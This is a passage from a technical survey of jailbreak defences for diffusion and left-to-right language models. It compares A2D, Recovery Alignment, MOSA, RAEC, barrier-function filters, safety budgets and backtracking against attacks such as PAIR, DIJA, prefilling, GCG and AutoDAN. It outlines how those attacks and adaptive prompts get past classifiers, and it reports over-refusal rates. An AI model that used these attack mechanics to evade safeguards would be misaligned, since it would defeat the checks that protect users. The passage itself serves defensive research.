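| Right to left | 76.9 → 8.8 | 54.4 → 7.5 | 79.4 → 0.6 |
| Most confident first | 76.3 → 12.5 | 56.3 → 17.5 | 83.1 → 1.3 |
| Least uncertain first (entropy) | 75.0 → 9.4 | 53.1 → 12.5 | 84.4 → 0.6 |
| Random | 73.1 → 18.1 | 58.1 → 10.6 | 76.9 → 1.3 |

The gains hold in every decoding order, but PAIR still succeeds more than twice as often with left-to-right decoding as with right-to-left. Low figures for right-to-left decoding can be misleading, because a model can score well by producing nothing. Even before A2D, Dream's ASR on ReNeLLM was 0.0% in that order because it filled most of the output with end-of-sequence tokens.

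A harder test gives the model a harmful response with one sentence missing. A2D brought the ASR close to zero on all three models, while every other method left it above 60% on Dream. In the published example, the model fills the gap with end-of-sequence tokens instead of text, but leaves the harmful sentences on either side unchanged.

Telling the model to keep writing did not make attacks more successful. When Jeung and colleagues added instructions to write at length or never to end the response, LLaDA's ASR on ReNeLLM fell slightly, from 17.5% to 13.1% and 12.5%, respectively. They also tried other tokens as the stop signal, including the word "the" and a symbol the model had never seen. The ASR under DIJA was then 1.9–3.1%, against 1.3% with the end-of-sequence token, but general knowledge scores dropped by up to eight points. So the safety gain comes mainly from training on harmful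 contexts, and the choice of token matters more for the model's other abilities.

The idea also works outside diffusion models. A simple left-to-right version cut the success rate of prefilling attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 47.5% to 0.0%, but hardly changed that of PAIR attacks (11.9% to 11.3%). This fits the results in the previous section, where training on partly written harmful answers protected mainly against prefilling.

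### The end-of-sequence probability as a warning

After A2D training, the probability of the end-of-sequence token is also a rough estimate of danger. Jeung and colleagues interpret the model as containing an implicit classifier. If c is the classifier's probability that the context is harmful, then approximately

p(end) = c

p(word) = (1 − c) × p_ordinary(word)

where p_ordinary is the model's usual prediction. With c = 0.95, a word that would normally have a probability of 0.80 gets only 0.04, so a decoder that picks the most probable token will end the response.

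If this approximation holds, the decoder may also stop when the classifier gives harm a low probability. With c = 0.30 and a most likely next word at 0.40, that word gets 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28, which is less than the 0.30 for "end". The problem would be greatest where many different words could come next, because the 0.70 is split among them. Anyone using the probability as an alarm can avoid this by setting an explicit threshold.

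Jeung and colleagues' system can refuse a request at the first denoising step. It rejects the request without generating anything if the end-of-sequence probability at the leftmost position is above a threshold. At that step, the response is still blank, so the check depends only on the request. On LLaDA-1.5, a threshold of 0.9 made refusals of the 520 AdvBench requests 6 times faster, with 1.6% over-refusal on XSTest. A threshold of 0.8 made them 19.3 times faster but rejected somewhat more harmless requests.

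The same probability could serve as a running signal later in generation. In one example, the model began to comply with a disguised request, but after the first sentence the probability rose sharply and the response ended. This use has been shown only in individual runs, whereas the first-step check has been tested on whole benchmarks, so it is unclear how often the signal would miss harm that develops later or interrupt a harmless answer.

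Reading the signal at the leftmost position helps because a high value near the end of the row may mean only that the answer is short. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Padding*, examined the practice of padding short training responses with end-of-sequence tokens. In LLaDA with a 1,024-position row, the probability of this token approached 1 at the far end before generation began. Once the decoder committed one there, positions ten places earlier became more likely to get one too. Even at the leftmost position, the token is ambiguous once generation is under way, because it may also mark the end of a finished answer.

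Kim and colleagues, several of whom also worked on A2D, recommend a single end-of-sequence token followed by a repeating cycle of seven different padding tokens. Their aim was to stop LLaDA from cutting its answers short, but the change might also make the safety signal cleaner, because the end-of-sequence token would no longer double as padding.

### Recovery Alignment trains the model to find a safe ending

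Recovery Alignment puts the model into a contaminated state and rewards it for getting out. Each training example starts with a request and a response from BeaverTails. The method masks the response to the level that row would have at step t, so a token stays visible with probability t/128. The model then denoises the rest in the usual way, and a reward model, here an existing network that scores text for safety and usefulness, rates the finished response. The aim is to maximise

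E[ R(q, finished response), starting from sₜ ]

where R is the score.

The update uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each response with the others in its group of six, using the same advantage formula as RECAP. It also requires the probability of the finished response, which would take a great deal of computation to work out over all the remaining steps. Yamabe and Sakuma instead use the probability that the network would assign to the response if it predicted the whole response at once from sₜ.

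Later starting points are harder, so the method introduces them gradually. At update u of U, the contamination step is

t = t_min + (u / U)(t_max − t_min)

rounded down. If t ran from 0 to 64 over 2,500 updates, for example, the model would start from step 32 halfway through training. This gave better protection at step 16 than choosing t at random, and using the maximum throughout failed to make the model robust. With t_max too high, the model learned to produce meaningless text that the reward model scored well. Training on harmful examples alone caused over-refusal, so Yamabe and Sakuma kept the harmless pairs in the dataset too.

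They tested LLaDA on the 100 JailbreakBench requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. The columns give the step at which they contaminated the row, and the figures are ASRs in per cent.

| Training | None | Step 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 2.0 | 17.3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 88.7 | 96.7 |
| MOSA | 0.0 | 6.0 | 24.0 | 46.0 | 79.7 | 94.7 |
| Same rewards, blank start only | 1.7 | 7.3 | 22.0 | 49.0 | 76.7 | 92.3 |
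| Recovery Alignment | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 50.7 |

The third row shows the ablation, which used the same reward model and algorithm as Recovery Alignment but always started from a fully masked sequence. On requests with no contamination, it performed within two points of Recovery Alignment. At step 16, it failed 76.7% of the time, compared with 8.3% for Recovery Alignment. Only the starting states differ, so this is a clean test of the two-probability argument.

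It is also a favourable test, because Yamabe and Sakuma contaminate the row in the same way during training and testing. Recovery Alignment did almost as well on PAD, a test that fixes a few phrases of its own, lowering the ASR from 67.3% to 1.0%. It did less well on DIJA, where the ASR fell from 92.0% to 35.7%.

Some of the benefit carried over to attacks that change only the prompt.

| Test on LLaDA | Original | Blank start only | Recovery Alignment |
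|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 44.3 | 26.3 | 10.0 |
| Crescendo (a gradual conversation) | 81.3 | 71.3 | 45.0 |
| ReNeLLM | 92.7 | 75.7 | 72.3 |

Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that harmful words must appear partway through any harmful response, whatever caused it, which gives the model another chance to notice them. On ReNeLLM, contaminated starts added only about three points. If ReNeLLM's disguise prevents the model from recognising the text as harmful, training it to recover helps little.

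The starting model also matters. MMaDA, a diffusion model for text and images, complied with 79.7% of the plain harmful requests before training. After Recovery Alignment, its ASR at step 16 was 34.3%, about four times LLaDA's.

Response length also limits how far the result extends. The trained models' failures depended largely on what share of the row was contaminated, so a given number of harmful tokens caused more failures in a 32-position response than in a longer one. But with 512 positions, the original models complied more often even without contamination, perhaps because a long blank row suggests a long answer and refusals are short.

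### MOSA puts a refusal in the middle

Xie and colleagues built MOSA on their finding about middle tokens in *Where to Start Alignment?*, a finding that other prefilling results only partly support. They reasoned that an attacker who can only write prompts has most influence over the opening of a response and little over the middle, so a refusal in the middle should be hard to remove. An automated search for prompts that elicit a compliant phrase succeeded 33% of the time at the first token and 2% at the thirtieth.

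MOSA defines the middle as tokens 20 to 60. For each harmful question, it selects one safe sentence, such as "therefore, I cannot answer this question", and one harmful continuation from prepared lists. It tries each sentence at every place in the window and keeps the best fit:

score(S) = maxₖ Σⱼ log p(Sⱼ at position k + j − 1)

reward = score(safe sentence) − score(harmful sentence)

A 10-token sentence has 32 possible positions in this window. If the refusal has a log-probability of −6 at its best position and the harmful sentence has −15 at its best position, the reward is 9. During training the reward rose to about 15–18. A reward of 15 means the refusal is about 3.3 million times as probable as the harmful sentence, with each at its best position. A penalty on KL divergence from the original model limits how much the rest of the model's behavior changes.

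Xie and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but the reward comes directly from the model's predicted probabilities. Training doesn't require generating a complete response and then scoring it, which helps explain why it took about 12 minutes on two graphics processors, while Recovery Alignment took about 16 hours on four newer ones.

Each safe sentence also contains an end-of-sentence token, meant to end the response early. If an attack controls the opening, the model may still begin to comply, but it should stop by about the sixtieth token. In practice, Xie and colleagues saw responses that began without a refusal, refused in the middle, and then became incoherent.

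They compared MOSA with an otherwise identical method that rewarded refusals at the start of the response. The average attack success rate (ASR) across eight prompt-based attacks on HarmBench, as scored by their own judge, was 73.9% for the original LLaDA, 29.9% with the refusal at the start, and 8.2% with MOSA. Results on AdvBench were similar (73.3%, 29.6% and 6.8%). They also redirected three of the attacks towards the middle tokens, and these succeeded only 3.8–5.1% of the time by the same judge's scores. MOSA did worst against attacks that hide the request in a story or metaphor, one of which had an ASR of 14.7% on HarmBench.

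This is good evidence for putting the refusal in the middle when the attacker can only send prompts, but it doesn't cover contaminated states. In the earlier table for Recovery Alignment, MOSA's ASR was 79.7% at step 16, close to the 76.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning from a blank start. Yamabe and Sakuma attribute this to MOSA training the model from a fully masked row. A refusal sentence that is very likely in the middle of a blank row may no longer fit once other words fill some of the positions.

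### Stopping, recovering and interrupting

The three methods handle the fraud script differently. Suppose the decoder has already committed "Tell", "their" and "frozen" in positions 1, 3 and 7. A model successfully trained with A2D fills the gaps with end-of-sequence tokens, leaving a meaningless fragment. Recovery Alignment rewards any safe and useful completion, such as "Tell people their accounts are not frozen." MOSA targets positions 20 to 60, so it doesn't address this sentence but is meant to break off the script later.

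Stopping is the easiest response to learn, because it is the same in every gap and always fits. Finding a safe sentence is harder, because the model must do it again for each arrangement of committed words. This probably explains much of the difference under DIJA, where the ASR was 1.3% with A2D and 35.7% with Recovery Alignment. DIJA's template has gaps for the model to fill, and a model that leaves them empty has resisted the attack. However, the two figures come from different request sets and response lengths, so they don't measure how much better A2D is.

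Stopping can't change what the existing words mean. It also gives the user no explanation, and a person who asked an innocent question may see only half an answer. A recovery in words can turn the draft into a warning or a refusal with reasons. Developers could combine the two by training the model to write a recovery while the draft still has room for one and to stop when it doesn't.

### What late contamination leaves to work with

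Under permanent commitment, some drafts are beyond the reach of any training. Let m(s) be 0 if at least one harmless response keeps all the committed tokens in state s, and 1 if none does. Each commitment rules out some endings and never brings any back, so

m(sₖ₊₁) ≥ m(sₖ)

and once m reaches 1 it stays there. Training can lower the model's actual risk h towards m, but not below it.

LLaDA had not generally reached that point at step 32. With Recovery Alignment, 49.3% of responses were harmless despite having about 32 harmful-answer tokens in place, so a safe ending was available in at least those cases. The harm had usually not happened yet either, since every fourth word of a set of instructions is rarely useful. On this evidence, writing a safe response that fits so many fixed words is very difficult, rather than practically impossible as Yamabe and Sakuma consider it.

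Many of the step-32 responses probably contained a warning in one place and usable content in another. GPT-4o classified 50.7% of the responses as harmful, but only 14.3% contained none of the phrases on a list of refusal wording. So at least 36.4% of all responses contained one of those phrases and were still classified as harmful. The list includes common words such as "However" and "illegal", so these weren't necessarily attempts to refuse. Llama Guard judged harm differently and put the ASR at 28.3% on the same test.

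An experiment on ordinary questions suggests why committed text has such a strong influence. Liao and Li (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the State*, had LLaDA, Dream and a newer LLaDA model reason about 150 multiple-choice questions. They supplied the key evidence at step 20 of 32, when the models had usually settled on an answer. At step 24 they masked either the answer alone or both the answer and the reasoning, and had the models fill in the masked text again.

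With correct evidence, accuracy was 41.3% with nothing masked, 55.6% with only the answer masked, and 96.7% with the reasoning masked too. The old reasoning led the model back to its old answer despite the correct evidence. Masking only the most influential reasoning tokens helped less. In one comparison, the best partial version reached 70% accuracy, against 99% for masking everything. On questions with free-form answers, Dream gained only one point from masking the reasoning.

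None of this work tested harmful requests, but a late refusal faces a similar obstacle. The model may recognise the danger at step 32 and may still have blank positions for a refusal, but the words already committed keep steering the rest of the response towards the harmful answer. Masking the whole response removes those words and returns the model to the blank row, where its refusal training is strongest. The original LLaDA complied with only 2.0% of the plain harmful requests from a blank row. Restarting helps less against a disguised request because the disguise remains in the prompt, and PAIR succeeded against the same model 44.3% of the time from a blank row.

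## Can decoding rules keep each new token within a safety limit?

A decoding rule can keep a safety score within a fixed limit at every step, as long as there is always a permitted token. Whether this keeps the response harmless depends on the score, which usually comes from another trained model. Such rules change which token the decoder chooses next, but not the language model's weights. The simplest rule inserts a refusal word when the model shows some tendency to refuse. Barrier functions and safety budgets instead reject tokens that would cross a numerical limit.

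### Committing a refusal before it fades

Wang and colleagues found that when LLaDA and Dream gave unsafe responses, they had often predicted refusal words early on, but the decoder never committed them. Their decoding rule, Refusal-Aware Early Commitment (RAEC), commits these words while they are still likely. Like DiffuGuard's randomised selection, RAEC changes which predictions the decoder commits first, but it looks specifically for refusal words.

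RAEC uses the list of refusal words from those experiments, which they chose by giving each token v the score

score(v) = average of [ p_aligned(v) − p_base(v) ]

over harmful requests, the first eight steps and the first eight positions. The list leaves out words that are also common in answers to programming problems. A second list has ten words that suggest compliance, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Step". They picked these by hand from the most common words in unsafe responses.

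At each masked position, RAEC adds up the probabilities of the refusal words (r) and of the compliance words (c). It then checks three conditions:

- r is at least τ, which is 0.00589 for LLaDA and 0.00221 for Dream
- r is at least c + 0.001
- at least one refusal word is among the ten most probable tokens for that position

The threshold τ is the 95th percentile of refusal-word probability on the programming problems. If all three conditions hold for three steps in a row, the decoder commits the most probable refusal word at that position, in addition to the tokens it would normally commit. The rule applies only during the first eight steps and to the first eight positions, and it commits at most two words per response.

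Here is how one position in a LLaDA response might develop, with invented probabilities.

| Step | r | c | Refusal word in top ten? | Steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.002 | no | 0 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.012 | yes | 1 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.030 | yes | 0 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.020 | yes | 1 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.022 | yes | 2 |
| 6 | 0.060 | 0.025 | yes | 3, so commit |

Step 1 fails because r is below the threshold, and step 3 resets the count because compliance words are ahead of refusal words. At step 6 the decoder might commit "sorry" with a probability of 0.04, even if the most likely word for that position is "To" at 0.50. "To" isn't one of the ten compliance words, so it doesn't count against the refusal. The rule therefore acts on quite weak evidence, and it may force in a word that barely signals refusal, such as "but".

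The table gives the ASR in per cent, with Llama Guard as the judge.

| Test | LLaDA | LLaDA with RAEC | Dream | Dream with RAEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 1.28 | 1.60 | 1.92 | 0.00 |
| StrongREJECT under DIJA | 8.63 | 6.71 | 3.83 | 0.96 |
| JailbreakBench | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| JailbreakBench under DIJA | 8.00 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| HarmBench | 28.75 | 23.25 | 10.00 | 5.25 |
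| HarmBench under DIJA | 40.50 | 34.00 | 26.50 | 12.75 |

Dream improves on every test, and its ASR on HarmBench roughly halves. LLaDA improves less overall, and on StrongREJECT it does worse by one response out of 313. PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites its prompts, still succeeds against LLaDA 36% of the time, down from 48%. Two people also read the JailbreakBench responses under DIJA and found larger improvements than Llama Guard did (14% to 7% and 12% to 8%).

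The smaller differences are hard to interpret. When Wang and colleagues varied the settings on those 100 requests, the ASR ranged from 5% to 9%, compared with 8% for ordinary decoding. Removing the 0.001 margin over compliance words gave 9%. Limiting the rule to the first two steps gave 5%, even though the rule needs three consecutive steps and so should never trigger in a two-step window. Either the code differs from the published algorithm or the three-point difference from ordinary decoding is within the noise.

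RAEC barely affected accuracy on school arithmetic (LLaDA fell from 54.66% to 54.44%) or on sorting news stories by topic. But neither task includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, where a forced "sorry" would do the most damage.

RAEC makes one or two refusal words permanent but sets no safety limit. The usual decoder writes the rest of the response and may still produce something harmful around those words.

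### Barrier functions

Engineers use control barrier functions to keep vehicles and robots away from obstacles. The function gives each state a safety margin, which is positive in the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. A controller may move towards the edge, but it must slow down as it gets closer. Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, applied this to left-to-right text generation. If b is the margin, the decoder may add a token only if

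b(text with the token) ≥ (1 − α) · b(text)

where α is between 0 and 1. The filter sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to 1. In a later paper, Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, proved that, by KL divergence, this is the smallest change to the model's predictions that satisfies the rule with certainty.

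Suppose α = 0.5 and the margin is 0.8. The next margin must be at least 0.4, and if it is exactly 0.4, the one after that must be at least 0.2. The text can therefore get closer to the edge of the safe region at each step without leaving it. After ten steps at the fastest permitted rate, the margin is about 0.0008. The rule would block a token that took the margin straight from 0.8 to 0.3, even though the text would still be in the safe region, because 0.3 is below the 0.4 minimum for that step.

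A barrier therefore ensures non-increasing risk only if α is 0, which prevents the margin from ever falling. At α = 1, the rule only requires the next margin to be at least zero, which makes it an ordinary blocklist. If the text starts outside the safe region, a larger α makes the rule stricter instead of looser. From a margin of −0.4, α = 0.5 requires the next margin to be at least −0.2, while α = 1 requires an immediate return to at least zero.

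If the margin were b = c − h, where h is the exact chance that the finished response is harmful and c is a limit below 1, the rule would always permit at least one token and guarantee a harmless finished response, as the decoder that rejects every increase in risk does. With c = 0.5, α = 0.5 and a current risk of 0.10, the rule allows a risk of up to 0.30 after the next token. In the earlier example, this blocks the branch with a risk of 0.82 and permits the one with a risk of 0.02.

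Miyaoka and Inoue used a sentiment classifier, which is much simpler. Their margin was the classifier's score for "positive" minus the higher of its scores for "neutral" and "negative". In the first experiment, Llama 3 8B continued the sentence "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but" 100 times, for 30 tokens each. The barrier filter blocked 138 tokens per response at α = 0.8 and 162 at α = 0.3, compared with 210 for the blocklist. A stricter rule can block fewer tokens overall because it keeps the text away from the safety limit, where many continuations would cross it.

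The second experiment, with 50 openings from Reddit, gave less clear results. A language model rated how natural and how positive the texts were.

| α | Tokens blocked per response | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |
| 0.2 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| 0.4 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| 0.6 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
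| 0.8 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| 1 (blocklist) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |

With α between 0.2 and 0.8, the barrier did about as well as the blocklist, and two of the four settings blocked more tokens than the blocklist did. Only α = 0 made the text much more positive, but it also made the language worse. One response ended in a string of cheerful hashtags, which kept each addition at least as positive as the last.

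Part of the difficulty is that the classifier learned from whole texts, but the filter applies it to fragments. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which a token-by-token filter may cut off before the second half. To address this, they generate several tokens at a time and check the margin only at the end of each group. With groups of three, all the finished texts were positive. Without the filter, choosing the better of two groups each time left 30% of texts non-positive, but choosing the best of five left none.

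### Barriers on hidden states

Neither experiment involved harmful requests. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested barriers on such requests, using a classifier applied to the model's hidden states (its internal activations). When the classifier's margin is too low, the method moves the hidden state towards the safe region and lets generation continue. In the training data, every token had the label of its whole response, so even the polite first words of a harmful answer counted as unsafe. This probably makes the margin more like a forecast of whether the whole response will be harmful than a check on what the model has already written.

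They tested nine fixed attack methods from HarmBench and one adaptive attack, which optimises its prompts against the defended model. The training data also came from the nine fixed methods, but covered different harmful behaviours from the tests. The table shows the ASR in per cent before and after adding the barrier.

| Model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50 → 0.00 | 70.00 → 53.00 |
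| Ministral-8B | 51.19 → 0.83 | 74.00 → 19.60 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.06 → 1.28 | 72.00 → 1.60 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89 → 0.66 | 62.00 → 24.80 |

Gemma's results show that a perfect score on fixed tests may mean little. No fixed attack succeeded, but the adaptive attack worked more than half the time, with a standard deviation of 23 points over five training runs. The successful prompts presumably lead to states that the classifier labels safe, or that a small correction doesn't change enough.

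Stronger steering blocks more attacks but also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. The method acts when the barrier condition fails, and a larger α makes its correction stronger. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the adaptive ASR from 24.80% to 12.67%, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 29.44% to 60.13%. Even at 0.01, steering cut the model's accuracy on school arithmetic from 24.94% to 12.95%, although the other three models lost little.

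Tran and colleagues prove that their correction satisfies the barrier condition, assuming that hidden states move in a nearly straight line over a single step. They say the guarantee applies to hidden states, depends on the learned barrier, and isn't a worst-case guarantee about the text. After the correction, the model can still give some probability to any token.

### A budget for the whole response

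A barrier checks only the text's current state, not how it got there. A safety budget adds up a penalty for each token and limits the total. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses this principle in a decoder called InferenceGuard. A cost model scores the response as it grows, and the total must not exceed a budget d.

Ji and colleagues want every response to stay within the cost budget "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. Limiting the average cost over many responses would be simpler, but it would let some responses exceed the budget. For example, if half the responses have a cost of 0.2 and the other half have a cost of 1.6, the average is 0.9, which is within a budget of 1.0.

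They therefore add the remaining budget z to the state, alongside the prompt and the partial response. It starts at d and changes with each token:

new z = (z − cost of the token) / γ

The discount factor γ makes later costs count for less. They used 0.999, so a cost at token 128 counts about 88% as much as one at the start. With γ = 1 and a budget of 1.0, three tokens costing 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 would have this effect:

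| Token | Cost | Remaining budget |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.6 | −0.1 |

The third token exceeds the remaining safety budget, although it would have fit at the start of the response. The decoder needs a different token that uses less than 0.5. The state has to include the budget because the best next token depends on how much the response has already used. Otherwise, the decoder would have to recalculate that amount from the whole text.

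The theorem is about an ideal decoder that minimises a modified cost. This cost measures only how well the response does its task while some budget remains, and it becomes infinite once the budget is gone. The theorem guarantees that if the best decoding policy has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget with probability 1, because any positive probability of exceeding the budget would make the expected cost infinite.

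The theorem assumes that at least one policy can finish within the safety limit, that costs are never negative, and that the model's internal state contains everything needed to predict them. The practical decoder replaces the infinite cost with a large finite penalty and searches a limited number of continuations instead of finding the best policy. At each stage, it samples 128 continuations, each 32 tokens long, and keeps the best 32 continuations.

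A second network, the critic, helps to judge unfinished responses. It has about 0.7 billion parameters and takes the language model's internal state and the remaining budget as inputs. Ji and colleagues trained the critic on five sampled responses to each training prompt. One output predicts whether any budget will be left at the end, and the other predicts how well the finished response will do its task. If the first output is 0.5 or less, the continuation gets the penalty even if it hasn't exceeded the budget yet.

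The experiments tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Alpaca, which has no safety training, and Beaver, which does, on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of prompts for studying safety. The safety rate is the share of responses whose total cost was within a budget of 10, and the reward is another model's rating of helpfulness.

| Model and decoder | Safety rate (%) | Reward | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
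| Alpaca, ordinary | 29.47 | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca, best of 500 with budget | 65.74 | 7.78 | 145 |
| Alpaca, InferenceGuard | 88.14 | 7.08 | 65 |
| Alpaca, InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04 | 6.81 | 71 |
| Beaver, ordinary | 75.89 | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Beaver, best of 200 with budget | 97.76 | 9.01 | 58 |
| Beaver, InferenceGuard | 99.7 | 10.26 | 39 |
| Beaver, InferenceGuard with critic | 100 | 10.27 | 39 |

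These are large gains, and checking the budget during generation clearly works better on Alpaca than choosing among 500 finished responses. But about 9% of Alpaca's responses still exceeded the budget, so "almost surely" describes the ideal decoder, not the one Ji and colleagues ran. Their decoder also takes more than 30 times as long as ordinary decoding. The same cost model guided the search and scored the results, so Beaver's 100% doesn't show that an independent judge would find the responses harmless, only that they met the budget according to that model. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

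The reported costs also conflict with the theorem's assumption that costs are never negative. With InferenceGuard, the average cost was −0.63 or lower, so the cost model evidently assigns negative costs to text it considers especially safe. A response could then start with a responsible-sounding passage that has a cost of −0.5, continue with one that has a cost of 1.3, and still be 0.2 under a budget of 1.0. If costs were never negative, the second passage would exceed the budget by itself.

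### An error in the score passes through

Both kinds of guarantee are about the score, and Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, work out what an error in it costs. An ordinary barrier lets the text come arbitrarily close to the edge, where any error could take it across. Their version keeps a minimum clearance ε. If the classifier used by the filter never differs from the one that defines safety by more than η, the true margin is at least

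ε − η

With a clearance of 0.10 and an error of at most 0.03, at least 0.07 of clearance remains. If the error can reach 0.15, there is no guarantee. The error bound has to hold for every possible input, which average accuracy on a test set can't establish. The bound also covers only disagreement between two classifiers, so if the one that defines safety misses a kind of harm, the extra clearance doesn't help.

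Small errors in the cost model add up under a budget. If the model understates each token's cost by 0.01, a 128-token response that just meets a budget of 1.0 may have a true cost of 2.28. A barrier avoids this because it scores the text afresh each time, but a single large error is enough to make it fail.

Searching through candidate continuations also makes classifier errors matter more. Suppose 950 of 1,000 candidates are harmful, and the classifier misses only 2% of the harmful ones while accepting all 50 harmless ones. The filter then passes 19 harmful continuations and 50 harmless ones, so 28% of the accepted continuations are harmful despite the low error rate. This share grows as the model becomes more likely to generate harmful text. An adaptive attack searches specifically for prompts that lead to classifier errors.

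### When no permitted token exists

A decoder that doesn't know the exact risk may reach a point where every available token breaks the rule. Suppose a response has accumulated a risk of 0.9 against a limit of 1.0 and is partway through an instruction, where any sensible next word would add at least 0.2. The response has no sensible way to continue within the limit, even though each earlier token stayed within it. The critic in InferenceGuard should help the decoder avoid such points, as long as its predictions are right.

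The published algorithms handle dead ends differently. Miyaoka and Inoue's filter goes through the vocabulary from the most probable token down until it has found 30 permitted ones, and has no rule for stopping if there are fewer than 30. At α = 0 it rejected about 350 candidates for every token it generated, so some of the tokens it chose must have had very low probability under the model. If no continuation is acceptable, InferenceGuard samples a second time and bars the failed tokens from the positions where they appeared. If that also fails, it proceeds with the best continuations it has, even though none is safe by its own measure.

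Some theoretical work seems to avoid the problem by treating the transformer as a continuous system. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a survey, describes barrier filters as a form of alignment at the time of use and reports that, for almost every choice of a model's weights, a toxicity classifier can serve as a barrier. The underlying result, in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, requires control over only the first token. Singh and colleagues, who work in the same framework, let the controller change the first token's internal representation by any amount, so a permitted change exists wherever such changes affect the score in the required way. A decoder can't make arbitrary changes because it has to choose from a fixed vocabulary, and Singh and colleagues say their guarantees don't describe a deployed language model.

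The decoder can always stop. Stopping adds no text, so it leaves a barrier margin unchanged and uses none of a budget, but it may leave a sentence unfinished. If the user hasn't seen the fragment yet, a service could replace it with a standard refusal. *RBCBF* combines a barrier on the next token with the option of going back. It treats a violation as the result of risk that has built up over the response, uses that buildup to choose a step to return to, and changes the token probabilities from there. The paper reports fewer harmful responses and fewer repeated violations than earlier rollback methods.

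### Limits on diffusion decoding

A diffusion decoder makes both kinds of limit harder to apply. A few scattered words among masks don't form a text that a classifier can score. The decoder also commits several tokens at once, and each may be acceptable alone while the combination breaks the rule, as with "She sell". But the network predicts the whole response at every step, so the decoder can apply a rule to a complete draft from the beginning.

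*Search-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models for Constrained Generation* (2026) uses this. At each step, it searches for a complete sequence that stays close to the network's prediction and has a low total violation, with each rule weighted by importance. *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2026) is closer to a running budget. It tracks how well the response has satisfied a constraint so far. If the response is falling short, it gives helpful tokens a larger probability boost at the next step, and the boost shrinks when the response catches up. Unlike a hard limit, this makes unhelpful tokens less likely without ruling them out.

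*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) presents CoDA, a decoder for agents that enforces a security policy for each task. At every denoising step, CoDA finds the parts of the predicted text that the policy covers and restricts them to permitted values before the next update. For example, if the policy lists three approved email recipients, the decoder would have to choose one of them for the address field. A separate system has to supply the policy, so CoDA can't correct a policy that approves the wrong recipient.

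*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) offers the strongest guarantee. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a sequence from left to right with a fixed amount of memory, which is enough to enforce a date format or a list of forbidden phrases. At each step, the method samples exactly from the network's predictions, conditioned on the whole sequence obeying the automaton. It therefore rules out combinations of tokens that would break the rule. At least one permitted way to finish always remains, because the tokens that the decoder commits come from a complete sequence that obeys the rule.

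The method doesn't cover richer rules such as context-free grammars, which describe nested structures like those in program code. The paper also warns that the method could help produce well-formed but malicious tool calls. Nobody has a practical automaton that recognises dangerous instructions however they are worded, so limiting that kind of harm still requires a learned score.

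## When should a model reconsider text it has already committed?

A model should reconsider harmful text as early as possible, and before the user sees it. In the published tests, discarding nearly all of a harmful draft worked better than patching it. Reconsidering a refusal is riskier, because a decoder that can withdraw a mistaken refusal can also withdraw a correct one.

Permanent commitment avoids that risk, but it preserves harmful text committed early as well as early refusals. Free revision lets the decoder remove either, so its effect on safety depends on what triggers a revision.

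One argument for revising is that harm may be easier to recognise than to prevent. At the start, the model has only the request, which may be disguised. A few sentences later, it also has its own draft, which shows more clearly where the response is going.

### Starting again with a reset token

A left-to-right model can only append tokens, but it can write a signal for the surrounding software to delete text. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) added a special reset token to the vocabulary for this purpose. When the model produces this token, the service returns only the text after it. The earlier text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model identify what went wrong.

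The first stage of training closely resembles the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues. For a request x, a safe response y⁺ and an unsafe response y⁻, the loss is

loss = −E[ log p(reset, y⁺ | x, start of y⁻) ] − E[ log p(y⁺ | x) ]

The start of y⁻ has a random length, but a safety classifier must already classify it as unsafe, so that the model has unsafe text to react to. This stage had little effect by itself, as the trained Llama-3-8B used the reset token in only 0.2% of its responses to harmful requests.

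Preference training made the model reset more often, in 49.9% of its responses to the same requests. The training used two kinds of pairs. In one, the model learned to prefer an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe response over the complete unsafe response. In the other, it learned to prefer a safe response over one that started safely, reset and then became unsafe.

The table compares it with a Llama-3-8B trained on the same data without backtracking. AutoDAN, like GCG, searches automatically for prompts that get past a model's safety training. All figures are percentages.

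| Test | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, backtracking | Responses with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 5.2 | 1.5 | 49.9 |
| Prefilling | 85.0 | 2.6 | 98.9 |
| GCG | 62.5 | 16.5 | 69.0 |
| AutoDAN | 84.0 | 37.0 | 84.5 |
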